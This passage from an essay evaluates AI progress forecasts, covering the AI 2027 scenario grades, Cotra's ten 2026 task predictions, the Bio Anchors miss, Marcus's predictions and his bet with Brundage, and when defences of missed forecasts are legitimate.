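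A critic at Second Thoughts argued that the most important measure was how much AI speeds up its own development, which the authors had graded at only 17%. They replied that the grade was low mostly because they had reduced their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. By November, they thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, so a closely related measure had gone from one of the worst grades to ahead of schedule in nine months. AI research may have sped up that quickly, but the estimates are also too rough to justify much confidence in either grade.

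### Ten predictions for 2026

Cotra used a format that is easier to check. In mid-January 2026, Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, one with about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. Their status in mid-August, by Cotra's own scoring with help from two AI models, was:

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
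| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
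| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities implied that models would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August they had completed about three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones, close to the predicted totals. After also considering the timing, Cotra judged that models were reaching milestones 30–50% faster than expected.

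Mathematics was furthest ahead, while planning parties and weddings, which involves weeks of dealing with guests and suppliers, was not ahead. This fits the view that ability grows fastest where a program can check the answer, though five areas are far too few to prove it. Cotra also noted that most of the tasks were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than a typical job.

An older forecast by Cotra failed for the simpler reason that it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparison with the brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the forecast was close on spending and the price of computing power, but that algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the predicted 30%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead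 of a 3.7-fold one. Cotra had warned at the time that the estimate for algorithms was based on "very little research".

Experts have also given late dates in surveys, but their answers depend heavily on the question. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Yet machines that did every task better than people could presumably do every job too. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. The academics answered about three years before METR's report on Anthropic, so their answers don't take that evidence into account.

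### Predictions and bets by critics

Marcus also publishes predictions for specific years. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged his seven core predictions for 2024 to be pretty much right, with o3 as a possible exception. They included a price war and many models at about GPT-4's level. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

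Marcus's record is good, but some of his predictions were not very risky. Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of fast progress, gave only about a 9% chance to dramatic change by the end of 2026. Both men expected a year without AGI, so its absence is weak evidence of which of them understands AI better. Marcus also scored his own predictions, as the AI Futures Project did with its own, and a claim such as "agents didn't turn out to be reliable" leaves a lot to the scorer's judgment.

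His bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, is clearer. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agreed on ten difficult tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs to be more than 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000) to expect to come out ahead. Marcus could think AI had a 50% chance of success and find the bet attractive, so accepting it required much less confidence from him than offering it did from Brundage. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters give Marcus an 83% chance. The bet has a year left to run.

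Another sceptic's list, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, has the same deadline. It predicts that people will broadly agree that language models are reaching a plateau, and that models still won't write clever prose or think of great business ideas. The results of 2026 make the plateau look unlikely. The list also predicts that AI will beat many different kinds of unfamiliar video games by then, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this prediction was, if anything, too cautious.

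Optimists have also been wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* records a guess by the researcher known as Davidad that AI would probably be improving its own algorithms in a closed loop by December 2026. METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own counts against that guess.

Some critics only reject a forecasting method. *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* reports that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called it misguided to predict future abilities from METR's graph, and that Witkin thought no meaningful conclusions could be drawn from it. They may be right, and critics don't have to make forecasts. But a year of events can't refute a position that predicts nothing, so someone else's failed forecast shouldn't count in its favor.

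### When a defence is legitimate

Forecasters facing a missed date or an embarrassing failure often reply that the trend still holds. This reply is good if they named the trend beforehand and the test could have shown a break. The April 2026 revision qualifies because METR's new suite and three new models could have shown the slowdown Kokotajlo expected. METR's June test of Claude Mythos 5 supports the reply less well because it had no upper limit. The two curves for *AI 2027* make it an awkward case, since its authors can fairly say that the trend matched their model, but readers had seen the other curve.

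A second reply is that *the failure was temporary*. Kokotajlo wrote that the past ten years had been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome", and the ARC-AGI scores are a striking example. But a list of limits that models have overcome leaves out those that remain, and we can't use it to tell whether a new failure is temporary. The reply is much stronger when it includes a date by which the limit should be overcome. Kokotajlo gave one for continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, which he thought AI might mostly have by January 2029 or 2030.

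Blaming the measure is legitimate if its flaw would have mattered whichever way the result came out. The move from time horizons to uplift meets that standard. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed, and the uncertainty about the required horizon could have made his dates too early or too late. Forecasters who find fault with a benchmark only after a bad score deserve more suspicion, as do critics who dismiss a benchmark only after models have passed it.

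Finally, forecasters can reply that the date was a mode, not a median, provided they gave both at the time. Kokotajlo's public statements in early 2025 gave 2028 as his median, although the AI Futures Project admits that it didn't report the medians very prominently. Lifland was still relaxed about the distinction in August 2026, when he said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he and his co-authors had tried to depict what was most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever". Forecasters have to choose some date for a scenario, but readers can't judge a miss unless they know how likely the forecasters thought that date was.

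### Did failures on unfamiliar framings change the dates?

Failures on reworded problems seem to have had little direct influence on the forecasts. The forecasters explained their main revisions by changes to the forecasting model, time horizons, coding uplift, revenue and the speed of research at Anthropic. None of those explanations depended on a model failing a reworded problem or recommending a walk to the car wash. When Kokotajlo reviewed the supposed limits of current AI, he took two seriously: continual learning and the amount of data that models need. He doubted that either would have to be solved before AI greatly sped up research.

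Lifland came closest to allowing for such failures. In December 2025 he adjusted the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of suitable training data. Either reason could include a failure to carry skills over to unfamiliar framings, but he did not estimate that separately.

Uplift and revenue indirectly reflect how well AI handles different framings. Engineers give AI the problems they actually have, including badly worded ones, and customers stop paying if the answers are useless. A forecast based on these measures therefore requires fewer assumptions about benchmarks than one based on time horizons. It can still mislead if companies use AI only for their most clearly specified work, because revenue could then grow quickly even if AI still couldn't do the rest. In November, the forecasters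 relied heavily on METR's assessment, whose public figures again came from well-specified tasks.

For these forecasters, most failures on unfamiliar framings don't matter unless they hold back AI research itself. In the exchange at Second Thoughts, Lifland said everyone agrees that automating research takes more than coding. Some think AI that can do all the coding could soon help develop the remaining skills, or that skill at coding will carry over well enough. Others think the remaining skills will be a bottleneck.

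Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, cited preliminary results in August in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no such answers and dropped their most ambitious ideas too early. If newer models still do this, full automation of research could come later than 2027 even if every benchmark trend continues.
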